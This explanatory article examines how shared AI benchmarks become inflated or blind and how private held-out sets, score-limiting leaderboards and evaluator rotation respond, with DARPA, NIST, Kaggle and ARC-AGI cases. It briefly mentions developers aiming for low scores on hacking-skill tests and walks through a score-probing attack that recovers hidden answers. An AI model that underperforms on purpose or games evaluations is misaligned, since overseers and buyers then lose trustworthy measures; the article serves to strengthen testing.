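# Private held-out test sets and evaluator rotation as remedies for shared blind spots in AI testing

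## How a test that everyone uses becomes a target

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. The tasks might be a few hundred mathematics problems with their answers, or faulty computer programs with automatic checks of whether a model has repaired them. In an often-cited definition, Raji and colleagues add a social condition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021): a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as its shared way of comparing methods. Benchmarking in computing began with hardware buyers, who ran the same program on several machines to decide which one to buy. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), public buyers relied heavily on standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly, while private firms could use cheaper, less rigorous methods.

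AI models learn from examples called training data. To find out whether a model has learned anything general, developers try it on test data, which are examples that were not used in training. If the training data included a test question and its answer, the model may simply reproduce the answer, and its score then measures recall. Researchers often set aside a further portion, the development set, to check progress so that they can leave the test data alone until the end. A test set is called held-out (or private) when its tasks are withheld from the people who build the models.

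### Why developers care about scores

Developers publish benchmark scores with new models, and many other people act on them. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) list among these users engineers deciding what to change in a model, firms choosing which model to buy, regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, and journalists reporting on the field. A developer that beats the previous best score gains downloads, citations and trust. The EU AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, and Branford and Kraft interpret it as making benchmark results part of the decision on whether such a system may go on the market.

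Some developers also tie their own safety precautions to test results. For example, a model that scores high enough on a test of hacking skill needs stronger safeguards before release. On these tests, developers are tempted to aim for a low score rather than a high one.

In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

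A score on a few hundred mathematics problems is informative because models that are good at mathematics tend to do well on those problems. That link holds until developers work on the score directly, when they can find ways to raise it without improving the underlying ability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates this pattern with a schematic curve in which proxy performance keeps climbing after independently measured quality has peaked. The schematic does not show the size of the divergence on any actual benchmark.

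### Leakage, selection and look-alike training

A common test becomes a common target by three routes, and only some of them involve anything a developer would recognise as cheating.

Leakage can be unintentional. Developers train large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) on material from the web, which includes published benchmarks, worked solutions, and forum threads about the hard questions. The presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination.

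Selection can inflate a score even when no test question ever enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of which would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and tries each on the same 200-question test. Luck alone spreads the results, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the luck of each version were independent, the best of the 20 would on average land about 1.9 standard deviations above the truth, at roughly 76%. The developer releases that version and prints 76% in the table, and on a fresh test it drops back to 70%. (Versions of one model tend to stumble on the same questions, so the real gain from picking the winner is usually smaller.)

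Meta appears to have used a bolder form of selection for Llama 4, a family of language models it released in 2025. Branford and Kraft cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is only one insider's remark, but he had little obvious reason to invent it.

Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers also pick training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, with an effect similar to memorisation. They present this as an assumption that people in the field make. It would be hard to prove, because practice on similar tasks is also the ordinary way to teach a skill. Overfitting to a test means a gain in test score that does not carry over to comparable tasks outside the test. A model that improves equally on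 SWE-bench and on other repair work has learned to repair software, whatever its developer intended.

### Inflated scores and untested hazards

Two quite different things can go wrong with a test, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

A hospital might buy a model because it correctly answered 92% of a well-known set of drug-interaction questions that had been on the web for three years. If the model gets only 71% right on new questions of the same difficulty, the original score overstated its ability, even though the test covered the right subject.

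Now suppose the 92% score is accurate and holds up on new questions, but all the questions, old and new, are neatly typed. On the wards, nurses paste in scanned notes that are sometimes missing decimal points. The model reads 1.5 milligrams as 15 and gives advice without flagging the dose. Nobody had tested for that. Keeping the drug-interaction questions secret would have exposed an inflated score, but it would not have caught this error, because the secret questions would have been neatly typed too.

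Jarmak similarly separates three conditions for coding tests, and a failure of each undermines a different inference. A pass supports a claim about ability only if the benchmark matches the intended work, the model had not already seen the solution, and the checking procedure rejects wrong answers.

Gaps in coverage seem to be common. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or did not define it. Slightly under half had no reported evidence or argument that they measured it. One of the two authors had earlier analysed 20 question-answering datasets with other colleagues and found that several leaned toward questions about men and Western places. A developer whose model scores well on such a dataset can still learn little about how it handles questions about other people and places.

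Sharing a test makes either fault common to all the developers who rely on it. Suppose any set of tests has a 30% chance of missing a particular hazard. If five developers each wrote their own tests, and their omissions were independent, the chance that all five would miss the hazard would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in 400. If all five use the same tests, the chance is 30%. Real omissions are never fully independent, because people who write tests read the same papers and worry about the same things. Separate tests would therefore protect less than this calculation suggests, but they would still help. A shared blind spot is a fault that several developers miss because they rely on the same tests or testers.

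The scoring of abusive language is a likely place for a shared blind spot. Many researchers use a benchmark called RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on a single automatic service, the Perspective API, to score model outputs for toxicity. Branford and Kraft describe it as an accepted standard despite known limitations and biases. Developers who rely on the service's scores will all miss any kind of abuse that it does not detect.

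If a popular benchmark leaks onto the web, every developer who trains on web text may pick up the same questions, which inflates all their scores together. Because no developer stands out, a buyer comparing the models sees a plausible ranking, even though none of the models may perform as well in use as their scores suggest. Developers are also rewarded for topping the shared test and gain little from working on problems outside it, so anyone is less likely to find the hazards it doesn't cover.

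The proposed remedies change who holds the tests or who does the testing:

- **Private held-out test sets.** A curator, meaning the body that writes, stores and administers the test, keeps the questions from developers, as the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles do with part of theirs.
- **Secret government evaluations.** A state body runs tests whose contents it does not disclose.
- **Evaluator rotation.** Developers replace, at intervals, the outside body that tests a model or reviews their safety claims, an idea from financial audit, where some rules replace the lead auditor and others the whole firm.

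Keeping test questions private mainly addresses inflated scores. Rotating evaluators is meant more to find untested hazards, since a new evaluator may try something the previous one never thought of.

### Withheld test data at DARPA and NIST

Researchers were withholding test data decades before large language models existed. In the United States, the practice followed a loss of confidence in AI research. John Pierce, who had managed the teams that invented the transistor, complained that builders of AI systems wrote elaborate programs that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything certain from them. Government funding stopped. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting it in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and doubt that any other kind of programme could have won funding in the United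 States at the time.

Wayne worked at DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), he enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement body, to create and maintain shared speech data, and he judged his programme by how well systems recognised that speech. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech that DARPA funded in 1986, already came with separate training and test sets.

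Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes how one early round worked. About half of the recorded sentences went to training, and the organisers divided the rest into a development test and an evaluation test. Carnegie Mellon University and the research firm BBN received the chosen test recordings in the last week of February 1987, ran their own systems on them and reported the results in March. Speakers also visited both sites and read sentences aloud into the machines, which usually processed only three to five in half an hour.

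The rules forbade the teams to tune their systems to the test material by analysing it repeatedly. But the rules allowed so many exceptions, for comparing grammars, algorithms and system designs, that Pallett conceded the material would be of limited use afterwards, since such extensive use "constitutes training on test material". Both teams also had the full pool of 2,200 sentences, written by BBN, from which the organisers drew all the test sentences, so some of the grammars used in the tests were already adapted to those sentences.

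The 1987 tests also had the other fault. To test systems meant to work with any voice, the organisers picked ten speakers, seven men and three women, with some attention to regional accent. The records list nine as white and give no race for the tenth. A system that failed badly with Black speakers could have scored perfectly on that portion, even if the organisers had kept the recordings completely secret.

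The arrangement settled into what its participants called the common task, which Liberman (2018) describes in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*. At the start of a project, NIST published a detailed evaluation plan, scoring software, and training and development data. It withheld the evaluation data for periodic public tests, where participants had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another. Many researchers disliked this at first and compared it to being back in first grade. But the public scoring software let them measure the effect of each small change themselves, and people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. The withheld evaluation data mattered because this practice, which engineers call hill climbing, speeds up overfitting as well as real progress.

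Liberman concludes that the method worked and mostly prevented exaggeration. He knows the history firsthand, but he also belongs to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied much of the data. He also has no field without withheld tests to use as a comparison.

Progress from one year to the next was also hard to measure, because a new test might be easier than the last one and participants might have learned a reused one. The *Fall 2004 Rich Transcription (RT-04F) Evaluation Plan* (2004), for a DARPA speech programme, addressed both problems. It required DARPA's contractors to run the same system on a new test and on a guarded "progress" set, under special rules for using and disposing of the data. Teams could also run a stored copy of the previous year's system on the new test. The plan prohibited changing a system's settings in response to anything learned from processing the test data.

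For its translation tests, NIST (2008) required participants to submit their translations of the "progress" set and then destroy all evidence of having had it. It preferred teams that had completed earlier evaluations and decided on newcomers case by case. A second, "current" set stayed secret for less time, because NIST released its reference translations after scoring so that teams could study their errors. NIST reused the progress set unchanged in 2009 and 2012. By then its rules also barred teams from training on any text from July 2007, the month the original test material came from, and from inspecting the test data before the evaluation ended (NIST, 2012). NIST (2013) published the whole progress set in April 2013, so it could no longer serve as a secret test.

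Teams in these translation evaluations received the source texts on their own computers, while NIST kept back the reference translations. Such a test is now called a semi-private set, because its tasks are unpublished but reach the developer's machines whenever a model is tested. The set's secrecy depended on participants keeping their word. NIST had some leverage over them because they signed an agreement to take part and had to attend a workshop and discuss their systems in detail.

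*The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) describes a contest, running since August 2020, in which systems decide whether a given person is speaking in a telephone recording. NIST built the contest from previously unexposed portions of two speech collections. It split the evaluation data into a progress subset and a test subset, and it posts public leaderboards for both.

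## What hiding a test set prevents, and how each use wears it out

Keeping the tasks secret prevents leakage and makes it much harder to train on similar tasks. It doesn't prevent selection, because a developer who sees only scores can still release whichever version did best. Each score also reveals a little about the hidden answers, so after enough scores, developers can fit their models to the test without seeing it.

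### How far luck can move a single score

A test is a sample of all the tasks its curator could have written. Suppose a model would solve a share p of those tasks. It scores 1 or 0 on each task, with a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent tasks divides that variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between the score and p due only to which tasks the curator chose.

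| Tasks in the test | Standard error if p = 50% | Standard error if p = 90% | Range holding about 95% of scores if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6.7 points | 4.0 points | 37% to 63% |
| 120 | 4.6 points | 2.7 points | 41% to 59% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 47% to 53% |

A curator who wants to halve the error has to write four times as many tasks. The formula also understates the error when tasks resemble one another. If a test has twelve puzzles about mirror images, and a model that fails one tends to fail the rest, the twelve provide little more information than one would.

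Comparing two models is more precise than the table suggests if both take the same test, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. If two models each solve half of 120 tasks but get different results on only 12, the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points, compared with 6.5 points if they had taken separate tests of the same size.

### What repeated scoring gives away

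*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) begins with the easy case, in which a curator scores k models on the same n hidden tasks and someone fixed all k models before seeing any score. The chance that at least one score is more than ε from its true value is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). To keep that chance below 5%, the curator must allow a margin ε that grows roughly with √(log k / n), so it rises very slowly as models are added. On 1,000 tasks, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 points for 100 models and 8.0 points for 10,000.

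But developers look at the last score before deciding what to try next, and the guarantee does not cover models chosen this way. Blum and Hardt show that someone who deliberately exploits the scores can push the error up in proportion to √(k / n). Making a hundred times as many submissions then multiplies the error by ten, whereas it added about two points in the case the guarantee covers.

In a variant of their attack, with round numbers for illustration, the hidden test has 10,000 yes/no items and the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

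1. The attacker fills in 400 answer files at random and submits them all. Each scores close to 50%, typically missing it by about half a point in either direction.
2. Whenever a file scores below half, the attacker swaps every answer in it, so that 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
3. For each item, the attacker takes the answer that most of the 400 files now give.

After the swaps, the average file is right on 50.4% of the items, so the right answer leads on average by about 3.2 votes out of 400. Chance moves the lead by about 20 votes in either direction, but a lead of 3.2 is enough to make the majority right on about 56% of the items. On new items the same procedure gets 50%, because the attacker has learned only which files happened to score well on this test.

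The standard error on 10,000 items is only half a point, so a score of 56% would look like overwhelming evidence of skill. Keeping the best of the 400 random files would have produced only about 51.5%, so most of the inflation comes from combining the information in the individual scores.

In their own version, Blum and Hardt discarded the files that scored below half instead of inverting them. They imitated the scoring rule of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, using 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public ranking. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000. The combined file got a greatly inflated score on the public ranking but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, and Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works whenever the rounding is finer than about 1/√n for n public labels, which is 1.6 percentage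 points for 4,000 labels.

Small tests wear out much faster. By the same arithmetic, 400 random files on a test of 120 yes/no items would yield a combined file that scores about 93%. If the curator reports exact scores, an attacker can more simply submit one file, then change a single answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals all 120 answers in 121 submissions.

Random guessing would fail on a puzzle that asks for a whole drawing or a worked-out number, since nearly every file would score zero. But a developer with dozens of decent model versions can do something similar without meaning any harm, by merging the versions that scored well on the hidden test or copying their settings into the next version. This is a good reason to limit repeated testing, as the organisers of ARC-AGI do.

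### Giving out fewer clues

A curator can also keep scoring models but reveal less each time. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this helps. If the curator's replies so far fit into b bits, the developer could have seen at most 2^b histories, and the chance of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. An exact score on 120 tasks can take 121 values, so it carries almost 7 bits, while a pass or fail carries one.

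Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the old one:

1. The curator chooses a step, say one percentage point, and starts with nothing on the board.
2. A developer submits a model, and the curator works out its error rate on the hidden tasks.
3. If that error rate beats the one on the board by more than the step, the curator rounds it to the nearest whole step and posts it.
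4. Otherwise the curator posts the old figure again.

If the leaderboard shows an error rate of 20%, a model with an error rate of 19.4% doesn't change it, and the developer learns only that the model was not clearly better. A model with an error rate of 18.7% lowers the displayed rate to 19%. Since an error rate can't fall below zero, the leaderboard can change only about 100 times, however many models the developer submits.

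Blum and Hardt prove that the error then grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n, even if the developer exploits the replies in every possible way. They can guarantee this because the Ladder only tracks the best model so far and gives no accurate score for the others. Earlier researchers had shown that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² models chosen in response to earlier scores.

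The right step is hard to guess before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new model with the previous best task by task and posts a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. They admit this rule is a heuristic, but it held up against their attack, even after they adapted the attack to it.

They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality. It swapped a few places in the top ten, but the differences from Kaggle's own ranking were too small to be statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the trial mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

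Later work found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that lets contestants overfit severely when the test is small, and small tests most need protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant controls. If a contestant has ten accounts, the curator needs to write roughly ten times as many items for the same accuracy.

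Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout takes a different approach. The curator checks the developer's own figures and says as little as possible when they are right:

1. The developer holds a training set, and the curator holds a hidden set drawn from the same source.
2. The developer measures something on the training set, for example that a model answers 84% of the questions correctly, and asks the curator to check it.
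3. The curator measures the same thing on the hidden set.
4. If the two figures are close, the curator confirms this and adds nothing.
5. If they are far apart, the developer has overfitted, and the curator returns a figure blurred with random noise in place of the exact result.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for answering questions about a collection of records so that no answer depends much on any one record. It lets the curator safely perform a number of checks that is exponential in n, the size of the hidden set, as long as the developer overfits no more than about n² times. A developer whose figures are mostly not overfit can therefore keep requesting checks almost indefinitely.

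Applying this to a language model is awkward because the web text it learned from looks nothing like a test. The curator would need to publish some tasks from the same pool as the hidden ones to serve as the visible set. Engineers would also lose some feedback with either defence. DARPA's speech teams liked measuring the effect of every small change, but the Ladder hides small changes by design, so teams would need a separate development set to measure them.

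### Less wear than the theory allows

These results describe the worst a clever attacker could do. Researchers who re-examined heavily used tests found that ordinary developers had done surprisingly little damage.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. They took new pictures from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 2,000 new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on both the old and new sets.

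Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop could have come from chance in which new pictures were selected, from years of tuning to the old ones, or from the new pictures being harder. Chance was too small an effect to explain the drop, since a score measured on 10,000 pictures is accurate to within about one point.

Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones to separate the other two causes. If tuning had caused the drop, the newer models should have dropped further, because researchers had had more time to fit them to the old test. Instead, the best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

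This argument depends partly on measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model made nearly three times as many errors on the new pictures, while the simple method made less than twice as many. The models' almost unchanged ranking is more persuasive, since heavy tuning would probably have helped some of them more than others. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest of their new pictures, which suggests that difficulty caused the drop.

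Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner check because the platform randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part before the contest begins. Contestants receive all the test items without answers and submit predictions for all of them. Until the deadline they see only their score on the public part, but the score on the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

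In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the public and private scores almost always rose together. Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. One of the largest contests, on predicting which insurance policy a customer would buy, received 24,532 submissions. Among its best submissions, the public score overstated the private score by about one point. With 59,657 public test items, the standard error is 0.2 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, but a one-point gap would rarely mislead anyone.

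The exceptions are more worrying for small hidden tests. One of the contests with a large gap had a public test set of 90 items. Another used brain-activity recordings from only seven people and did not split the recordings at random. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that the common practice of limiting how often people use a test may not make results more reliable, and that differences between the public and private data may be the more pressing problem. The evidence supports this for large tests with a random split, but not for a test of 55 or 120 tasks.

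Blum and Hardt had already suggested that ordinary use does so little harm because most people check only whether a new score clearly beats their previous best, which is more or less what the Ladder does. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined the related habit of repeatedly using the same data to choose a model's settings, and found no harm in about 60% of runs. It also cites theoretical work in which overfitting by reuse becomes harder when a test has many possible answers.

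In both checks, reuse and selection were the main ways a score could become inflated, because researchers trained the picture classifiers on a separate set of pictures and Kaggle withheld the answers. With language models, leakage and training on similar questions can make a public score far too high even if the developer looked at it only once. Roelofs and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence of how much hiding the questions helps, and researchers have to measure that effect on language models directly.

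### When announcing the test works better

Economists have asked whether an examiner should hide a test. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares teachers who prepare pupils only for the exam with drivers who slow down only where they expect police.

Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine drivers $100 for each watched mile on which they speed. If drivers don't know where the police are, speeding costs them an average of $10 a mile, so a driver who gains $5 a mile by speeding will obey the limit along the whole road. If the police announced their positions, the same driver would slow down for those 10 miles and speed through the other 90.

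Announced patrols work better for a driver who gains $20 a mile by speeding. Hidden patrols no longer deter this driver anywhere, while announced ones would still prevent speeding on 10 miles. Lazear concludes that an examiner should tell pupils exactly what will be on the test when learning is hard for them, and be vaguer with pupils who learn easily.

A hidden AI test works the same way. Developers will improve their models across a whole subject only if the reward for a good score, multiplied by the chance that the test covers a given skill, outweighs the effort and expense of improving that skill. This may well hold for mathematics, where a high score brings customers and training on one kind of problem helps with others. It is less clear for a rare hazard that takes months to fix and that the curator may never test. For such hazards, a published list of ten could achieve more than a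 secret sample from a hundred, as long as somebody checks those ten properly.

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) considers a worker who has two tasks and knows better than the employer which one is easier. If the worker knows the pay formula, they can concentrate on the easier task. An employer who conceals how much each task will count gets more balanced effort, but the worker bears more risk for the effort put in. Concealment helps mainly when the employer needs both tasks done well. An AI developer would face a similar risk if a secret formula decided whether its model could go on sale.

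### A simulated market with private benchmarks

Both economic models leave out most of the people who act on test scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that includes them. Six AI companies compete over 40 simulated months in a market with 51 groups of customers. The simulation also has an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator and four types of investor. In some runs, fixed rules determine all the decisions. In others, language models decide how the companies, the regulator and the investors act.

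Each company's model has an ability level in each of six skills: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out multi-step tasks with tools). A benchmark gives each skill a weight, and a model's score is the weighted sum of its abilities plus noise. The companies never see the weights, but they guess them from their scores and invest accordingly. Customers weight the skills according to their own needs. Dave and colleagues measure the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble that benchmark.

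They ran the market with 13 benchmarks under five arrangements, which differed in how closely the hidden scoring weights matched the public ones. They measured the match by the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when the proportions are identical.

- All the benchmarks are public.
- Eight are public, three partly private and two private, roughly as in 2024 and 2025.
- Private scoring dominates, and the hidden weights stay fairly close to the public ones, with a target cosine of 0.95.
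- All the benchmarks are private, and the hidden weights differ more, with a target cosine of 0.85.
- The benchmarks are withheld but keep exactly the public weights, which isolates the effect of reporting scores later.

When the language models made the decisions, going from all public to all private shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. When the hidden weights matched the public ones exactly, the pattern disappeared, and the gap on each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs.

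Changing a test's weights can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model's ability is 0.70 in reasoning and 0.50 in knowledge. It scores 0.55 on a public medical test weighted 75% knowledge and 25% reasoning. If the hidden version is weighted 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning (a cosine similarity of about 0.85 between the two sets of weights), the same model scores 0.61. The model has not improved and its users are no happier, so the gap between score and user satisfaction grows by six points. If the public test were mostly reasoning, the same kind of shift would move weight to knowledge, the model's weaker skill, and lower its score.

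In the simulation, companies invest heavily in reasoning because the benchmarks as a group reward it, and their knowledge lags behind. They then earn credit on the hidden clinical test for reasoning rather than knowledge. This effect depends on the other benchmarks in use. When Dave and colleagues started the market with a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs, although the instruction-following gap still did.

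Most of the result comes from the scoring formula, and little comes from changes in the companies' behaviour. In the rule-based runs, rescoring the companies' final abilities with the hidden weights accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps. The hidden weights are therefore the crucial assumption, and Dave and colleagues wrote them by hand. They based the target cosines on correlations between related benchmarks and on earlier measurements of inflated scores, but did not test whether any real hidden set shifts credit towards the skills developers are already good at.

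The simulation also doesn't model memorised answers separately. The difference in weights represents contamination, practice on similar tasks and deliberately harder hidden questions together. A curator therefore can't use its count of 10 gaps shrinking and three widening to estimate how much secrecy would reduce contamination, which is the main reason for keeping questions private.

Several other choices in the simulation favour a market driven by public rankings. No company enters or leaves, the companies run no safety tests of their own, and nobody tells the simulated strategists to work out the hidden weights, though a real developer might try to. Customer satisfaction is calculated with a formula, using needs that Dave and colleagues assigned from surveys of how different professions use AI. If they count only the customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switch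 between shrinking and widening. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, which seems the right use for it.

The hypothesis still deserves a curator's attention, because writing the hidden questions separately from the public ones, perhaps years later and with different authors, can easily change the mix of skills. Splitting one pool of tasks at random, as Kaggle does, avoids most of that but keeps any gaps in the pool. By the end of a simulated run, safety accounts for about 22% of what customers need but only about 15% of the weight across the 13 public benchmarks, and a random split would carry that shortage over into the hidden tests.

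## ARC-AGI's hidden test sets, version by version

Anyone who builds a test with both public and hidden tasks has to decide how similar the two sets should be. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles for AI models, the hidden tasks closely resembled the public ones. In the third, the organisers deliberately made them different. They have also published their rules, their scores and some of their doubts, which makes ARC-AGI the best-documented example of how a private test holds up over time.

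The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, now runs the series. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and has its own unstated rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill the largest closed outline with red. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to draw the correct output. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, so a solver has almost no chance of guessing the output.

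ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

### Public, semi-private and fully private tasks

Anyone can download the public tasks, which include 120 evaluation tasks for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes another 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones. ARC Prize reserves the fully private tasks for its annual contest, whose entrants submit their code and never see the questions. It tests commercial models only on the semi-private tasks, because companies keep their best models on their own servers.

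ARC Prize protects the semi-private tasks mainly by contract. Its *Official Testing Policy*, as of November 2026, requires developers to agree to zero data retention, meaning that they will not store the questions or their models' answers. ARC Prize keeps web search off during tests because a search query could leak part of a task. It also tells developers not to use the test to repeatedly score and tune a model during development, though a company that releases a new model every month may still have each one scored.

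Some of the companies whose models are tested also help fund the test. When ARC Prize launched its verification programme, it announced donations from five AI labs towards building ARC-AGI-3. Its policy gives donors no access to hidden tasks and no power to delay results, which ARC Prize publishes within 30 days of a model's release. Staff and board members must disclose any shares, jobs or advisory roles at a company under test and stay out of decisions about it. A commercial service also needs revenue of more than $10 million a month to qualify, on the theory that a company with that many customers has to build models that are good at more than puzzles.

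ARC Prize admits that tasks may still leak, so it releases a new version roughly once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. If that gap shrinks over time, the hidden tasks may have become as familiar to the models as the public ones.

This warning sign is hard to interpret once scores are high. By November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* shared the top score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A model with that score on the hidden tasks can score at most 1.5 points higher on the public ones, so any such gap will be small whether or not anything leaked.

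### A three-point limit with 120 tasks

Independent developers can also submit systems, often built on a commercial model. ARC Prize verifies a few of them, and accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize states these limits only for outside submissions.

The three-point limit is too strict for a test of this size. Suppose an honest system would solve half of all possible ARC-AGI-2 tasks, public or hidden. With 120 tasks in each set, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 6.5 points between its two scores. Four tasks out of 120 are 3.3 points, so the system passes only if its two results differ by at most three tasks. That happens about 35% of the time, so the rule would reject roughly two out of three such systems.

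Stronger honest systems would pass more often, because high scores vary less by chance. About 55% would pass at a true accuracy of 90%, and about 70% at 95%. A dishonest system with a true accuracy of 60% on public tasks and 50% on hidden ones would also score within three points on the two sets, and so pass, about one time in nine. To accept 95% of honest systems with a true accuracy of 50%, ARC Prize would need to either raise the limit to about 13 points or keep it at three and use about 2,100 tasks in each set.

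These figures are based on the assumptions that the tasks are independent, the two sets are equally hard on average, and each task is scored as right or wrong. Tasks that share a trick would spread the scores further apart. But ARC Prize says it calibrated the difficulty of the two ARC-AGI-2 sets closely. If tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, this would bring the scores closer together, and a larger share of honest systems would pass.

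### How the first two versions weakened

No leak of hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 has come to light. Chollet and colleagues nevertheless believe that AI companies' models have overfitted to both versions, because the hidden tasks were too similar to the public ones. A developer could exploit that similarity without seeing a single hidden task, by a method that *ARC-AGI-3* sets out:

1. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
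2. The model tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers, which is easy because each puzzle has one correct grid.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and starts again with the improved model.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles, which might be enough to cover the rules behind the hidden tasks. Suppose every hidden task combined two of 100 basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling a hole. There would be 4,950 possible pairs, and a million random puzzles would include each pair about 200 times. A model trained on those puzzles would have been trained on the rule behind nearly every hidden task, even if it had never seen the hidden grids.

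The 2025 contest offers some evidence that look-alike puzzles can help on tasks that never leaked. The winning team, from NVIDIA, relied heavily on generated look-alikes and on further training during the test. Its fairly small model solved 24% of the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The team used both methods together, so its score doesn't show how much the look-alikes added.

For the companies' models, the main published evidence is a fragment of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize had given it the grids as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI's own display uses those colours for 3 and 6. Picking two different colours at random from the ten in that display would match both about one time in 90.

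The model had almost certainly learned from ARC-AGI material. But the public tasks had been online since 2019, so it could have picked up the colour code from ordinary web pages, without training on look-alike puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they can't determine whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or precisely measure how much it helped.

Comparing public and hidden scores can't settle this either. On ARC-AGI-2, a system built by Johan Land scored 76.1% on public tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones. The 3.2-point difference is just outside the limit in ARC Prize's current policy, but it amounts to only about four tasks and could easily be due to chance. So there is little sign that the system depended on having seen the public tasks. But if the underlying model had been trained on millions of similar tasks, both scores would have risen together, and the difference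 would still have been small.

### A different kind of hidden set

ARC Prize responded with a new format in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. Each task is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out how to win by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell and seeing what changes. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

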